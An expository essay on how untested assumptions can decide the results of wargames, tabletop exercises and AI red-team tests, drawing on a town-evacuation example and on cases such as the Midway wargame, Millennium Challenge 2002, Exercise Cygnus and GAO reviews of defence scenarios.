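# Sensitivity Analysis of Untested Assumptions in Wargames and AI Red-Team Exercises

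## What an exercise assumes and what it is used to decide

Sensitivity analysis is the practice of changing the assumptions behind a result and measuring how much the result changes. Analysts in many fields apply it to calculations, but it applies just as well to exercises, in which people or computers act out a situation that has not happened to help someone prepare for it or decide what to do about it. Military staffs play wargames, emergency managers hold tabletop exercises, and AI companies employ testers to attack their models. The designers of any such exercise have to make assumptions that hold most of the world fixed so they can study a small part of it. Sometimes the result depends on one of these assumptions that nobody examined, and a decision based on that result may then be wrong even though the exercise ran well.

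### Four kinds of exercise

A computer simulation needs no players. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a model as a representation of a system or process, and a simulation as the running of such models over time. A simulation can be expensive to build, but a computer can then run it thousands of times with small variations, and an analyst can count how often each outcome occurred.

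A wargame includes human players as part of its model. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists three essentials: players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard, and consequences to which the players must respond. If an automated system makes the decisions, the command classes the event as simulation-assisted analysis. A game between language models is therefore not a wargame under this definition, though its designers may call it one.

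The main product of a wargame is a record of what people decided and why. Players often have to make decisions they had not foreseen, according to the U.S. Army War College's *USAWC Wargame Handbook* (2015), and those can be the most useful part of the record. A wargame is a poor source of numbers because players choose differently each time, even from the same starting position. Most wargames also run only once, as Rubel points out in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), so a few lucky dice rolls can settle the result, and there are no other runs to compare it with. The UK Ministry of Defence concludes that a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible, but not that it is probable.

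In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and participants discuss questions about it without deploying any equipment, according to a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reproduced by the Naval Postgraduate School. Officials use these discussions to learn existing plans and procedures or to develop new ones, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). After a good tabletop, they have a list of gaps and a better idea of who is responsible for what.

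Practitioners disagree about what separates a tabletop exercise from a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation counts a seminar, a structured discussion with no formal ruling on what happens, as the loosest kind of wargame. Rubel regards an event as a discussion if its only data are what participants said, and he gives its findings less weight. His position is stronger where assumptions are concerned, because a participant can hold a false belief throughout a pure discussion without facing any consequences.

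In defence, red teaming is a broad term, which the UK Ministry of Defence uses for independent critical thinking that helps someone reach a better decision. In computer security and AI, it usually has the narrower meaning of testers playing the attacker against a real system and trying to make it fail. A red-team test of an AI model produces a set of successful attacks and, often, the share of attempts that succeeded. Unlike wargame players, who make real decisions in an invented world, red-team testers play an invented attacker against a real system, and many of their assumptions concern that attacker's skill and resources.

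### Assumptions and scenarios

US military planners distinguish facts from assumptions. *The Joker Is Wild* (Marshall 2011), an article on how staffs should manage assumptions, quotes the definitions in Joint Publication 5-0, the American manual on planning operations. A fact is information "known to be true", while an assumption is a supposition about the present or future that is "assumed to be true in the absence of facts". Planners need assumptions to continue planning when they lack facts, but the manual directs them to try to resolve every assumption before they issue the order. Subordinate commanders adopt the assumptions of their higher headquarters unless they have proof to the contrary, though they should challenge any that look unrealistic.

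Exercise designers may also assume something they know is doubtful, or even false, because the exercise has limited time. The *Situation Manual Template* (2023), a fill-in document for exercise organisers, pairs "assumptions and artificialities" and gives limits of time and logistics as grounds for both. The planners' definition is therefore too narrow for an exercise. An assumption is any statement about the world that the exercise treats as true without establishing it, whether or not anybody believes it or has written it down. Marshall warns that planners may not even recognise the implicit assumptions in a decision.

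Suppose a town of 6,000 people lies on low ground beside a river, and forecasters think the river may flood it in 24 hours. Officials can order everybody out now, or they can wait 12 hours for a firmer forecast, which may show that nobody needs to leave. They run an exercise whose designers assume that the town's bridge stays open. The bridge carries 750 people an hour, so the evacuation takes 8 hours. The officials decide to wait, because they would still finish the evacuation with 4 hours to spare.

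The open bridge is one assumption. The scenario is the full set of assumptions for one run, which also includes the forecast, the traffic rate and the number of cars on the road. Military writers often use the word more narrowly, as the UK Ministry of Defence does when it uses "scenario" for the background story behind the crisis. The base case is the value the designers think most likely for an assumption, in this case an open bridge. An excursion is a less likely but plausible value, such as a closed bridge.

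Each complete run of the exercise is an iteration. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, used these terms in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a wargame project about Taiwan. Its designers built a base scenario from the most likely values of the key assumptions, ran it three times and then ran excursions, for 24 iterations in all. Repeating one scenario shows how much the players and the dice affect the outcome, but measuring the effect of an assumption requires changing it.

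Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves. In the town's exercise, an umpire looks up the traffic rate in a table. Other exercises rely on an expert's judgement, agreement among the players or a computer model. Each method has its own assumptions, such as the table's figure of 750 people an hour.

Sensitivity is how much a result changes when an assumption changes. If the bridge closes, everybody has to take the hill road, which carries only 300 people an hour, and the evacuation takes 20 hours instead of 8. The evacuation time is highly sensitive to the assumption that the bridge stays open. Analysts have numerical measures for comparing such effects, but the idea does not depend on them.

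### Uncertain, outcome-changing and decision-relevant assumptions

An assumption can be called important because it is uncertain, because the result depends on it, or because the decision does. The assumption that the bridge will hold is important in all three senses. The officials cannot be certain of it, and a closure would add 12 hours to the evacuation. A closure would also reverse their decision, because waiting 12 hours to order the evacuation would then leave 2,400 people in town when the water arrived, while an immediate order would get everybody out with 4 hours to spare.

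Other assumptions in the same exercise pull the three meanings apart.

| Assumption in the base case | How sure the officials are | Clearing time if it is false | Best choice if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge stays open | Nine chances in ten | 20 hours instead of 8 | Order everybody out now |
| Mobile phones keep working | Even odds | Still 8 hours, because wardens knock on every door | Still wait |
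| Each household takes one car | Doubtful | 11 hours instead of 8 | Still wait, since 11 hours fit into 12 |
| Moving the nursing-home patients is dangerous | Fairly sure | Still 8 hours | Order everybody out now |

An official who looked for the least certain assumption would spend the morning on the phone network, which makes no difference to anything. One who looked for large effects on the clearing time would find the bridge, but would rank the cars second and miss the danger to the patients, which doesn't affect how fast the town empties. But that danger is the reason for waiting. If moving the patients were harmless, an unnecessary evacuation would do little harm, and the officials might as well order it at once.

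A decision-relevant assumption is one for which some plausible change would alter the choice that the exercise is meant to inform. The change must be plausible because the list would otherwise be endless, since many far-fetched events could also alter the choice. Whether an assumption is relevant also depends on the particular choice. Suppose the officials were deciding between two equally distant shelters, both beyond the point where the hill road rejoins the highway. The closed bridge would make everybody 12 hours late to either shelter, so it would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

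Whether an assumption matters also depends on the rest of the scenario. The extra cars are harmless only while the bridge is open. If there were extra cars and the bridge were closed, evacuation by the hill road would take more than 24 hours, so even an immediate order would come too late for some people, and the officials would have to consider using boats.

Marshall separates most of these properties in his advice to military staffs. He first asks "So What?" about each assumption, then rates its probability, its sensitivity and its criticality, meaning what its failure would do to the plan. He notes that a planner may need an assumption for one portion of a plan without mission success depending on it. He uses "sensitivity" inconsistently, at one point for how easily the assumption itself shifts when conditions change and at another for how far the outcome moves. Only the second is sensitivity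 in the sense above. The separate ratings are still sound, and structured audits of assumptions need something like them.

Finding that an assumption is decision-relevant does not settle the decision. The town's officials might learn that the best choice depends on the bridge and still wait, because they prefer a one-in-ten chance of stranding 2,400 people to certain danger to the patients. Many people would judge otherwise. Or they might have an engineer inspect the bridge. Marshall would have them prepare a branch plan, a ready alternative in case the assumption fails. With the bridge open in every iteration, the exercise would not have prompted them to consider any of this.

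### Why designers fix assumptions

Fixing an assumption is not in itself a fault. Rubel remarks that a perfect representation of reality would be reality, and he regards omission as a strength when it lets players and analysts see the relationships under study. Too much detail can hide those relationships at least as much as a missing factor can distort them. His rule is to build in as much fidelity as possible while leaving out anything that has no clear connection with the game's purpose. NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that a desire for realism can completely ruin a wargame, because participants forget that they are there to make decisions.

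Time also limits how many assumptions an exercise can vary. Ten assumptions with two possible values each make 1,024 different scenarios. A computer may run them all overnight, but a team of human players can't, and the CSIS project's 24 iterations would have covered less than a fortieth of them. Fixing assumptions also makes it possible to compare runs. If the bridge, the cars and the traffic table all changed between runs, nobody could tell which change had affected the clearing time. The CSIS designers kept the same rules in every iteration for consistency.

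However, the result holds only under the conditions that produced it, which is why Rubel calls the knowledge from wargames "conditional". The town's exercise supports the statement that waiting is safe if the bridge stays open, but a one-page summary for the mayor could easily leave out that condition and claim more than the exercise supports.

### Training and analysis

How much an untested assumption matters depends on what people want from the exercise. Francis McHugh, whose 1966 textbook the UK Ministry of Defence quotes, advised designers to choose one main objective, either to give commanders experience in making decisions or to give them information for making decisions. NATO Allied Command Transformation makes the same distinction between learning games and analytic games.

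Suppose the town runs its exercise for training. The staff practise drafting the evacuation order, calling in the buses and telling the neighbouring county. Even if the bridge would in fact have closed, most of that practice would still be useful for an evacuation by the hill road. The benefit stays with the people who took part. It is reasonable in this setting to ask participants to accept the exercise's assumptions, because arguing about the bridge would use up the afternoon. The *Situation Manual Template* includes this advice, along with the reason that assumptions and artificialities are inherent in any exercise.

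Now suppose the town runs the exercise to find out whether 12 hours is enough. The result is a claim about the world, and it can be no more reliable than the assumption about the bridge, so that assumption is worth spending the afternoon debating.

Umpires in training games may also steer events. Rubel describes how controllers sometimes need a certain situation to arise at a certain point in a game, and so work backwards to decide what must have happened before it. He finds this most often in educational games, but also in research games. He argues that such games can still expose defects in a plan but cannot show who would win. If the town's umpire had let the last bus across because the next part of the training was about shelters, the recorded clearing time would be worthless as evidence.

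Training can tolerate untested assumptions only up to a point. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that games that understate or overstate the effect of some factor can teach false lessons, and a staff that has drilled ten times with an open bridge may come to count on it. Both the ministry and the NATO command accept that a game designed for one of the two purposes usually serves the other to some degree, so the way an exercise's results are later used is a better guide than its label to how much testing its assumptions need. An AI company can let new employees attack a model for practice without asking whether they resemble real attackers, but its managers need to answer that question if they cite the same session as a reason to release the model.

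## How designers choose which assumptions to vary

The assumption that the town's bridge is open could have entered the exercise in several ways. The mayor may have taken it for granted when she asked for the exercise, a planner may have written it into the scenario, or somebody may have copied a traffic table without noticing that it covers only normal days. By the time designers decide which assumptions to vary, many no longer look like choices, so it helps to trace the design from the beginning to see where each one came in.

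*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), written at the US Naval War College and the research organisation CNA, is a good guide to choosing which assumptions to vary. To explain why professional military wargames fail to meet their objectives, it divides a game into ten elements: objectives, scenario, database, models, rules and procedures, infrastructure, participants, analysis, culture and environment, and audience. For each element, it lists ways to fail and questions for the designer. Weuve and colleagues call their approach systematic but not strictly scientific, and they relied a good deal on their own memories of games that went wrong. Every element involves assumptions, although the list was not made specifically to find them.

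### The question, the objectives and the scenario

An exercise starts with a question from its sponsor, the person or organisation that commissions it. If a mayor asks whether her town can wait 12 hours before evacuating, she has already assumed that everybody will leave together. The town could instead move most residents now and keep the nursing-home patients in place until the forecast is firmer, but nobody will test that plan because it isn't part of her question.

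Weuve and colleagues want the sponsor, designers and analysts to agree on the objectives, since sponsors often begin with unclear goals and some questions don't suit a game. Sponsors may also have aims they would rather not state, and may press designers not to vary certain assumptions.

Civil emergency planners in the United States design exercises in the order set by the doctrine of the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP, 2020). They settle the purpose and scope, then the objectives and what evaluators will measure, and only then write the scenario. The scope covers the type of exercise, its location, its length and who takes part, all within the available money and staff. If a neighbouring county can't spare anyone, somebody else has to play its part, which means assuming how the county would behave. Planners usually take the hazard from an existing risk assessment,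 and they take on its assumptions too.

The scenario writer then adds the starting situation, the players' goals and resources, and who commands whom. Weuve and colleagues call a scenario artificially constrained if it offers fewer options than real people would have and the objectives don't require the restriction. In an AI red-team exercise, much of the scenario is a threat model, a description of who attacks the system and their goals, access, skill and resources.

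### Data, models and rules

Analysts and technical specialists supply the database, which holds the game's numbers, such as the size of each force and the range of its missiles. Conventional wargames can draw on widely accepted figures for weapons. *Pathologies of obfuscation* (Kollars and Schechter, 2021) applies the ten elements to games about cyber operations and finds that these games have no such figures. Security companies and classified military programmes each hold part of the data, and there is no agreed way to measure what a cyber weapon does. Designers therefore rely on whichever experts they have, and the control staff may have to invent a value during play.

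The models that turn players' actions into results may rest on assumptions made long before the exercise. Weuve and colleagues give the example of a simple air-combat model that was built for a logistics game and later reused in a game about air combat.

Rubel describes a worse case in an essay that Weuve and colleagues print as an appendix. Umpires in a large student game used the RAND Strategy Assessment System, a computer simulation, to decide the results of moves. The players commanding the air forces kept complaining about their losses and results. The staff investigated and found that the program gave friendly tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. Programmers had set that figure before infrared imaging and night-vision goggles came into use, and nobody running the game had known about it.

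Rules set the order of play and how much time each turn represents. Infrastructure also adds assumptions, such as when a local network in one building stands in for a worldwide one.

### Players, umpires and analysts

Designers choose a game's roles, recruit people to fill them, and assume that these people resemble the officials they represent and will make the best decisions they can. The resemblance is especially doubtful for the opposing side, because few people can reliably think like a foreign commander. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, advises designers to let that side use its capabilities fully and ignore any cultural restraint. This replaces a doubtful assumption with one that everybody knows is artificial. It suits a game meant to test whether a plan survives the most dangerous opponent, but not one meant to predict what the opponent will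 probably do.

More assumptions enter during adjudication, when the designers may have already finished their list. Rubel calls an umpire's ruling a "hand wave" when it allows something nobody has shown to be possible, such as a marine brigade joining up with its stored equipment at sea. He accepts such rulings in games about future forces if umpires keep track of them. Umpires also assume a great deal when a game runs late and the director skips to the next phase, because they have to guess what the players would have decided in the missing days. The players then start from the results of those guesses.

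Finally, analysts assume that they can explain what happened from their records. If umpires kept no notes and nobody documented the design, an analyst may credit a player's plan with a success that came from an umpire's arbitrary ruling or a shortcut in the design.

### Fix it, vary it or leave it to the players

A designer can fix an assumption, vary it, or leave part of it to the players. The town's designers, for example, can keep the bridge open in every iteration, open it in one iteration and close it in the next, or have someone play the county engineer who decides whether the bridge is safe.

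Weuve and colleagues borrow a distinction from the theatre between acts of volition, such as an actor pulling a trigger, and acts of nature, such as the gun failing to fire. A designer can leave acts of volition to the players, but acts of nature, such as a flood or a faulty missile, have to come from the designer, the umpire or the dice. Even with dice, someone has to set the odds.

Leaving a decision to a player replaces one assumption with another. The designers no longer assume that the engineer keeps the bridge open, but they now assume that the player will decide as a real engineer would. They also lose some control over the comparison between iterations, since the player may close the bridge at noon in one and at midnight in another.

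An assumption can also vary unintentionally. The Naval War College ran a game about critical infrastructure in 2017 and again in 2019, and Kollars and Schechter report that the relevant technology and organisations had changed in between. Financial firms, for example, had moved quickly to cloud computing. A difference in the games' results could have come from the players, the new technology or both.

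### Inputs and findings

Downes-Martin distinguishes what designers put into a game from what they can learn from it. Physical quantities, such as the probability that a missile destroys its target or the rate at which a port moves supplies, are inputs. Nobody can measure them in a wargame, because no real forces take part.

If the designers' table gives an interceptor a 70 per cent chance of destroying an incoming missile and the players fire 100 interceptors, about 70 will hit, because the dice follow the table. A reported success rate of 68 per cent would be the designers' own number with some random variation.

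The players' choices are findings, unlike the assumptions built into the game. Firing two interceptors at each missile rather than one lets through about 9 missiles in 100 instead of 30, if misses are independent, but uses up the stock twice as fast. The designers might learn that commanders fire two and run out on the third day. The day they run out is only partly a finding, because it also depends on the stock level in the database, so it holds only for that stock level.

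Varying an input can show designers how players' decisions depend on it. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of a hit, firing two at each missile lets 25 missiles in 100 through, and the designers can see whether commanders fire three instead. To find out which hit rate is right, they need test data or an engineer. In an AI red-team test, the model under attack is real, so its responses can be findings, but the attacker's skill and budget are still inputs.

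### Declaring what an exercise fixes

Organisers of civil emergency exercises often tell participants what they have held fixed. HSEEP's *Exercise Plan* (2020), a template for exercises in which people carry out their actual duties, has a section called "Exercise Assumptions and Artificialities". It describes assumptions as the "implied factual foundation" of the exercise, already in place when play begins. Suggested assumptions include that the scenario is plausible, that events happen as presented and that the simulation is detailed enough for players to react as they would in reality. Artificialities are restrictions that result from holding an exercise, such as allowing players to contact only the participating organisations and the staff who simulate everybody else.

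The programme's documentation is still a live matter, and Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) invited public comment on it in June.

Such a declaration gives everybody the same starting point and saves time. It can also prevent wrong conclusions, because an evaluator who knows that the hospital isn't taking part won't criticise the staff for failing to reach it. It is much less useful to a reader who wants to know how far to trust the result. The suggested entries would fit a flood, a chemical spill or a cyberattack equally well. "Events occur as they are presented" covers the open bridge along with every other event, so nobody has to write the bridge down or ask what would happen if it were closed. Elsewhere in the same template, players read that parts of the scenario may seem implausible, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the scenario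 is plausible.

In tabletop exercises, the statement of assumptions can be even shorter. HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020) has no separate section on assumptions, only a guideline that the scenario is plausible and that events occur as presented, though other versions of the template do include the section. The document that HSEEP calls the Ground Truth comes closer to a list of what planners fixed. They write it to prevent contradictions, and it records the scenario details that must stay consistent during planning and play.

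For wargames that inform decisions, *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) recommends that designers state their assumptions at each milestone and again in the final product. It calls for experts to check the assumptions before the design is complete and for an independent board to review them. It also recommends that designers use the game to test assumptions, including implied ones, rather than ask participants to accept them.

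### Rules for choosing, and how they mislead

Human players can't work through every combination of assumptions, so designers have to choose which ones to vary. They generally consider how much effect a change would have, how uncertain the assumption is, what another iteration would cost, and whether the change fits the objective. These criteria are reasonable, but each can lead a designer to vary the wrong assumption.

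The most natural choice is to vary the assumptions expected to affect the outcome most, but designers have to guess those effects before the game. Suppose the town's designers think heavy rain would slow traffic on the bridge by a fifth. The evacuation would then take 10 hours, which fits into the 12 that remain after waiting, so they keep the usual rate and use their second iteration for something else. If rain actually slows traffic by two-fifths, 600 people will still be in town when the water arrives. The designers can't discover their error from the exercise, because every iteration uses the usual rate.

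The designers could do better by working out which rate would reverse the decision. Any rate below 500 people an hour would leave some residents behind, and a traffic engineer can say whether rain might slow the bridge that much. A computer simulation can help find such assumptions before the players arrive, but only among those its users know about, and nobody would have thought to vary the night-flying figure in the RAND program.

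Choosing the most uncertain assumptions would lead the town's designers to the phone network, which is irrelevant. Rating uncertainty also requires people to know how much they know. Downes-Martin cites psychological research in which the least competent quarter of people tended to rate themselves above average. He recalls a Naval War College game in which a number of players claimed world-class expertise in 20 or more new concepts. A confident expert can keep an assumption off the list when it belongs near the top. In cyber games, so many values are doubtful that choosing by uncertainty barely narrows the list.

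Designers tend to vary whatever is easy to change, because it takes less time and money. Changing a number in a table takes a minute, while changing the command structure may require new briefings and different players. Players' time is expensive, as Rubel points out, and military games almost always have to end on schedule. He suggests spreading objectives over a year's games instead of forcing them all into one, and designers could spread their excursions in the same way.

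Repeating a game also changes its players. Downes-Martin recommends bringing back the same core group when a game concerns new concepts, because novices mainly show how novices struggle. But by the second iteration, the group has more experience as well as a different assumption to deal with. New players avoid that problem but bring their own habits, so designers need several groups to separate the effects of the players from those of the assumption.

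Choosing assumptions to fit the objective keeps an exercise manageable, and designers probably question this rule least. HSEEP offers a model objective in which city staff must use the city's notification system to issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes. An exercise built around it would test the staff's speed, and its designers would have little reason to ask whether residents read the alert. Likewise, a game that compares military options can reasonably begin after diplomacy has failed, as Weuve and colleagues allow, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to negotiate.

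## How important assumptions go untested

Often nobody looks for assumptions worth varying, or a test exposes one and someone senior throws out the result. This can happen in at least five ways. Each has a known case, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### A factor missing from the model

An analyst can vary a factor only if the model includes it. In *Will to Fight*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018) found that most US military wargames and simulations either leave out soldiers' willingness to fight or include only minor proxies for it. The omission is odd, because American military doctrine treats war as a contest of wills.

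*Human Behavior Representation Using the RAND Will to Fight Model* (Hodges, Connable and colleagues, 2019) describes a RAND review of 62 military and commercial games and simulations. The commercial ones represented soldiers' behavior more realistically. In *Close Combat*, a 1990s computer game, soldiers feel fear, hug the ground under fire, and sometimes disobey senseless orders or run away. In nearly all the military simulations, from the 1960s onwards, soldiers fight on regardless. Hodges and colleagues call them "super soldiers", a phrase from a soldier who complained that the troops in one Army program needed no rest or sleep.

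To see whether this mattered, the team took the Infantry Warrior Simulation, an Army program that represents soldiers individually, and added parts of the psychological model written for *Close Combat*. Each simulated soldier has fixed traits, such as aggressiveness, but his state of mind changes as enemies shoot at him and his friends fall, and he may hesitate or flee. The team ran the same scenarios with and without this addition, so the study is a one-at-a-time test of an assumption built into the original program. Hodges and colleagues report 7,840 runs across two experiments.

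The team predicted that the addition would always change the soldiers' behaviour and the overall result, and it did. In one series of face-to-face fights over varying terrain, the odds of victory changed in every case and at least one soldier in ten fled. Kill ratios also changed, because frightened soldiers were slower to fire and the other side could gain an advantage. Hodges and colleagues suggest that the super-soldier results are off by at least 10 per cent, some by nearer 20 or 30 per cent and a few by around 60.

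It is unsurprising that the results "always" changed, because if a programmer lets simulated soldiers run away, some will, and the totals will differ. The size of the difference matters more, and Connable and colleagues describe the outcomes as significantly different only in some cases. Even a large difference doesn't show that the new results are closer to real combat, since the comparison was between two versions of a simulation, or that a general would have chosen differently. But the runs do show that the omitted factor can change the result substantially, so an analyst who leaves it out needs a reason.

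Hodges and colleagues accept part of this. They acknowledge that one set of experiments isn't conclusive, that human behaviour is irrelevant to some simulations with narrow technical purposes, and that any figure for a soldier's will is only a proxy for something nobody can measure directly. But they also report that their suggestion was dismissed when they raised the gap in a review of the Army Chief of Staff's annual wargame. They attribute the wider resistance to a belief that models of behaviour are too "squishy" and unpredictable.

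That belief is mistaken because leaving will to fight out of a model amounts to setting it at its maximum for everybody, a strong claim about both armies. An analyst who has no idea of the right value can still try a high one and a low one. A study of a war between Russia and NATO, for instance, could test whether its conclusion holds if some Russian units fight much less hard than others. Designers can also leave a whole country's will to fight untested, as when the CSIS designers assumed that Taiwan would resist an invasion.

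Connable (2026) writes in *From the Editor*, his introduction to a journal issue on will to fight, that the American services still had no official joint definition of the term in early 2026. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will ever produce a reliable general model of will to fight. If he is right, analysts will always have to treat it as a range of values.

### One premise behind a whole programme

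If all of an organisation's exercises share a premise, none of them can show what happens when the premise is false. The organisation may still feel that it has tested its plans many times, because it has run many exercises.

British officials rehearsed for a pandemic for more than a decade before Covid-19, and their largest exercises concerned influenza. More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. It was set in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. Its organisers concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. But by the seventh week the virus would already be everywhere, so participants had little reason to ask whether early testing, contact tracing or border controls might have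 contained it.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, was for influenza and focused on coping with mass illness and death much more than on preventing the spread. The Inquiry found that, as a result, officials had neglected the means to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale. It recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and outside "red teams" to challenge the government's advice and plans.

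At least one exercise departed from this premise. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, Public Health England held a small tabletop exercise called Alice about Middle East respiratory syndrome, a coronavirus disease. Participants discussed contact tracing and quarantine and asked for more work on both, but the exercise did little to change the national strategy.

Influenza was easy to defend as a base case because it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. The Inquiry accepted that giving it priority was understandable, though not to the effective exclusion of other diseases. The government's 2017 *National Risk Register* helps to explain how the others were left out. It put the possible deaths from pandemic influenza at up to 750,000, and those from a newly emerging infectious disease at up to 100. Anyone choosing scenarios by the size of their effects would have picked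 influenza. But the figure of 100 was an assumption that held only if an outbreak stayed small, and Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

It is unclear what a large coronavirus exercise would have achieved. Many of the improvements that Cygnus called for were unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, even though Cygnus simulated influenza, the disease officials expected. The government might have been just as slow to act on a coronavirus exercise. The shared premise explains why the plans included so little about containment, but it doesn't explain everything that went wrong.

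### Umpires who overrule the result

Some exercises do test a critical assumption, but then someone changes the result. In early May 1942, the Japanese navy gamed its coming attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, presided. During play, land-based American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which left *Akagi* only lightly damaged. *Kaga* stayed sunk but was back in action when the players moved on to later operations. A month later, the Japanese lost four carriers in the real battle.

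The story comes mainly from *Midway: The Battle That Doomed Japan*, which Okumiya wrote after the war with Mitsuo Fuchida, an airman who was aboard *Akagi* at Midway. Okumiya was the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, so he was both an eyewitness and an interested party. Fuchida is a doubtful witness in other respects. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully used Japanese records in *Shattered Sword* (2005) to reject his claim that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching their own attack when American dive-bombers struck.

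Even if Okumiya's account is fully accurate, it supports a weaker lesson than the one usually drawn from it. In the actual battle, the bombers from Midway hit no carriers, and aircraft from American carriers did the damage. Ugaki's figure of three hits by land-based bombers was therefore closer to the truth than the dice result, and an umpire who corrects a freak roll may be improving the game.

The assumption that did matter to the decision was where the American carriers would be. The Japanese plan depended on surprise, and the American fleet was expected to come out only after the attack on Midway had begun. By Fuchida and Okumiya's account, Ugaki, the same man who reduced the hits, asked the carrier force's staff during the game what they would do if enemy carriers appeared on their flank while their aircraft were away bombing the island. He got a vague answer and warned them to take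 care. Nobody then replayed the attack with the American carriers already in position, although this would have taken little effort with everyone still in the room.

Millennium Challenge 2002 was much larger and is better documented. The US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on the exercise, in which some 13,500 people tested new ways of fighting through live manoeuvres and computer simulation. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side, a fictional power in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so the Americans couldn't intercept them, and he struck first, with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. His attack sank 16 or more American ships in the simulation, depending on the account, including an aircraft carrier.

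The controllers refloated the fleet and continued. Van Riper later said they had told him where to put his air defences so that the Americans could destroy them, and had forbidden him to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up his command partway through and complained publicly that the exercise had become scripted.

General William Kernan, who headed the command, had said beforehand that the opposing side would be free to win. Afterwards his deputy, Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, denied that anybody had rigged the results and said that the controllers had constrained Van Riper only in some parts of the exercise, so that the planned experiments could go ahead. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if one side died on the first day and stayed dead, thousands of people would spend the remaining days doing nothing. Some defenders have also argued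 that the first attack succeeded because the simulated fleet was unrealistically close to the shore and its defences were poorly represented. But the command's own final report supported much of Van Riper's view, acknowledging that controllers had restricted the opposing side so much that the end state was scripted, which ensured an American victory.

Pace's argument is a good one for restarting, since the troops had come to practise and live landings can't wait for a simulated navy to be rebuilt. But it doesn't justify treating the restarted game as a test of whether the new methods would beat a capable enemy. The controllers could have recorded the opening attack as one complete iteration and the rest as another, under the stated assumption that the fleet survives the first day. Readers would then have two results and know which assumption differed between them. If the defenders are right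 that the fleet's position was unrealistic, a third run with the ships further out would have shown how much the position affected the outcome.

### Scenarios handed down from earlier studies

A favourable assumption can go untested without an admiral intervening if it is already written into the scenario. In the 1990s, each of the US armed services used its own assumptions to work out what forces it needed. These tended to favour the forces it already preferred, and senior leaders could not get past arguments about whose assumptions were right. In 2002, the Department of Defense created a process called Support for Strategic Analysis to give the services common scenarios. *Defense Strategy* (2019), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the shared scenarios then created a new problem.

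For each threat, three Pentagon offices were to write a general scenario, a plan for fighting and a detailed list of units. The services wanted a lot of detail for their computer models, and many people had to agree on it. One detailed list took one to two years to build and approve. It was then hard to vary, and the office responsible gave up making new ones in 2012. The Joint Staff stopped writing the plans in 2015 and retired all existing ones in March 2018, because they were out of date or did not fit the new defence strategy. The services kept using the scenarios and plans because they had budgets to prepare. Policy officials told GAO that the plans still relied on overwhelming force, which they considered unrealistic against an advanced adversary.

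Old scenarios can survive even a review intended to replace them. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, examined the four major defence reviews the Pentagon had completed since 1993 and found that each had added new contingencies to the existing ones. Those existing contingencies centred on defeating two cross-border invasions like the one that led to the first Gulf War. The services could therefore keep justifying the programmes they already had.

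GAO singles out the services' untested assumptions about readiness, meaning how well trained, equipped and staffed their forces would be when a war began. All four services tended to assume that readiness would be high, as official guidance directed. Yet they were themselves reporting readiness problems and expected rebuilding to take four years or more, so they already had evidence that the assumption was doubtful.

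Officials gave several reasons for leaving such assumptions alone. Service officials said they had few analysts and could change only a small part of the budget in any year, because most of it went on staff, existing forces and contracts. The updated scenarios of 2018 encouraged further analysis but did not require it. Pentagon and service officials also told GAO that the services hesitated to carry out or share bolder analyses that might put their own forces at risk. Officials who ran the process said the services had also used their part in writing the shared scenarios to make sure their favoured forces were included. An analysis that began from those forces and changed little was likely to support them, and GAO found that the services' work largely upheld the status quo.

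The Air Force, by contrast, did vary its assumptions for its 2019 budget request. It examined how risk would change with different rates of buying F-35 fighters and different levels of spending on munitions and base defence. It found that it could reduce risk by holding the F-35 purchase rate steady, instead of raising it, and spending the savings on munitions. GAO does not report whether the Air Force changed its purchases as a result.

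The Department of Defense accepted GAO's recommendations, including one that it name the key assumptions the services must subject to sensitivity analysis. But it disputed part of the diagnosis, maintaining that the process was sound but poorly executed, and that the services routinely carried out sensitivity analysis for internal use. GAO replied that it had acknowledged some such analyses but that important assumptions remained untested. Both statements can be true. A service may test many things privately, but senior leaders can't allow for a weakness in an assumption unless they see the test. Outsiders can't determine how much testing the services did, because GAO omitted the classified details of their problematic assumptions from the public version of its report.

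### Sponsors, superiors and senior players

The services had influence because they helped write their own scenarios. A few senior people can have the same kind of influence over a single wargame. In *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2014) calls them the "three witches", after those who mislead Macbeth. They are the game director's superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor with the sponsor's chain of command. He argues that all three try to influence the design, sometimes during play, although they are rarely design experts and have a conflict of interest.

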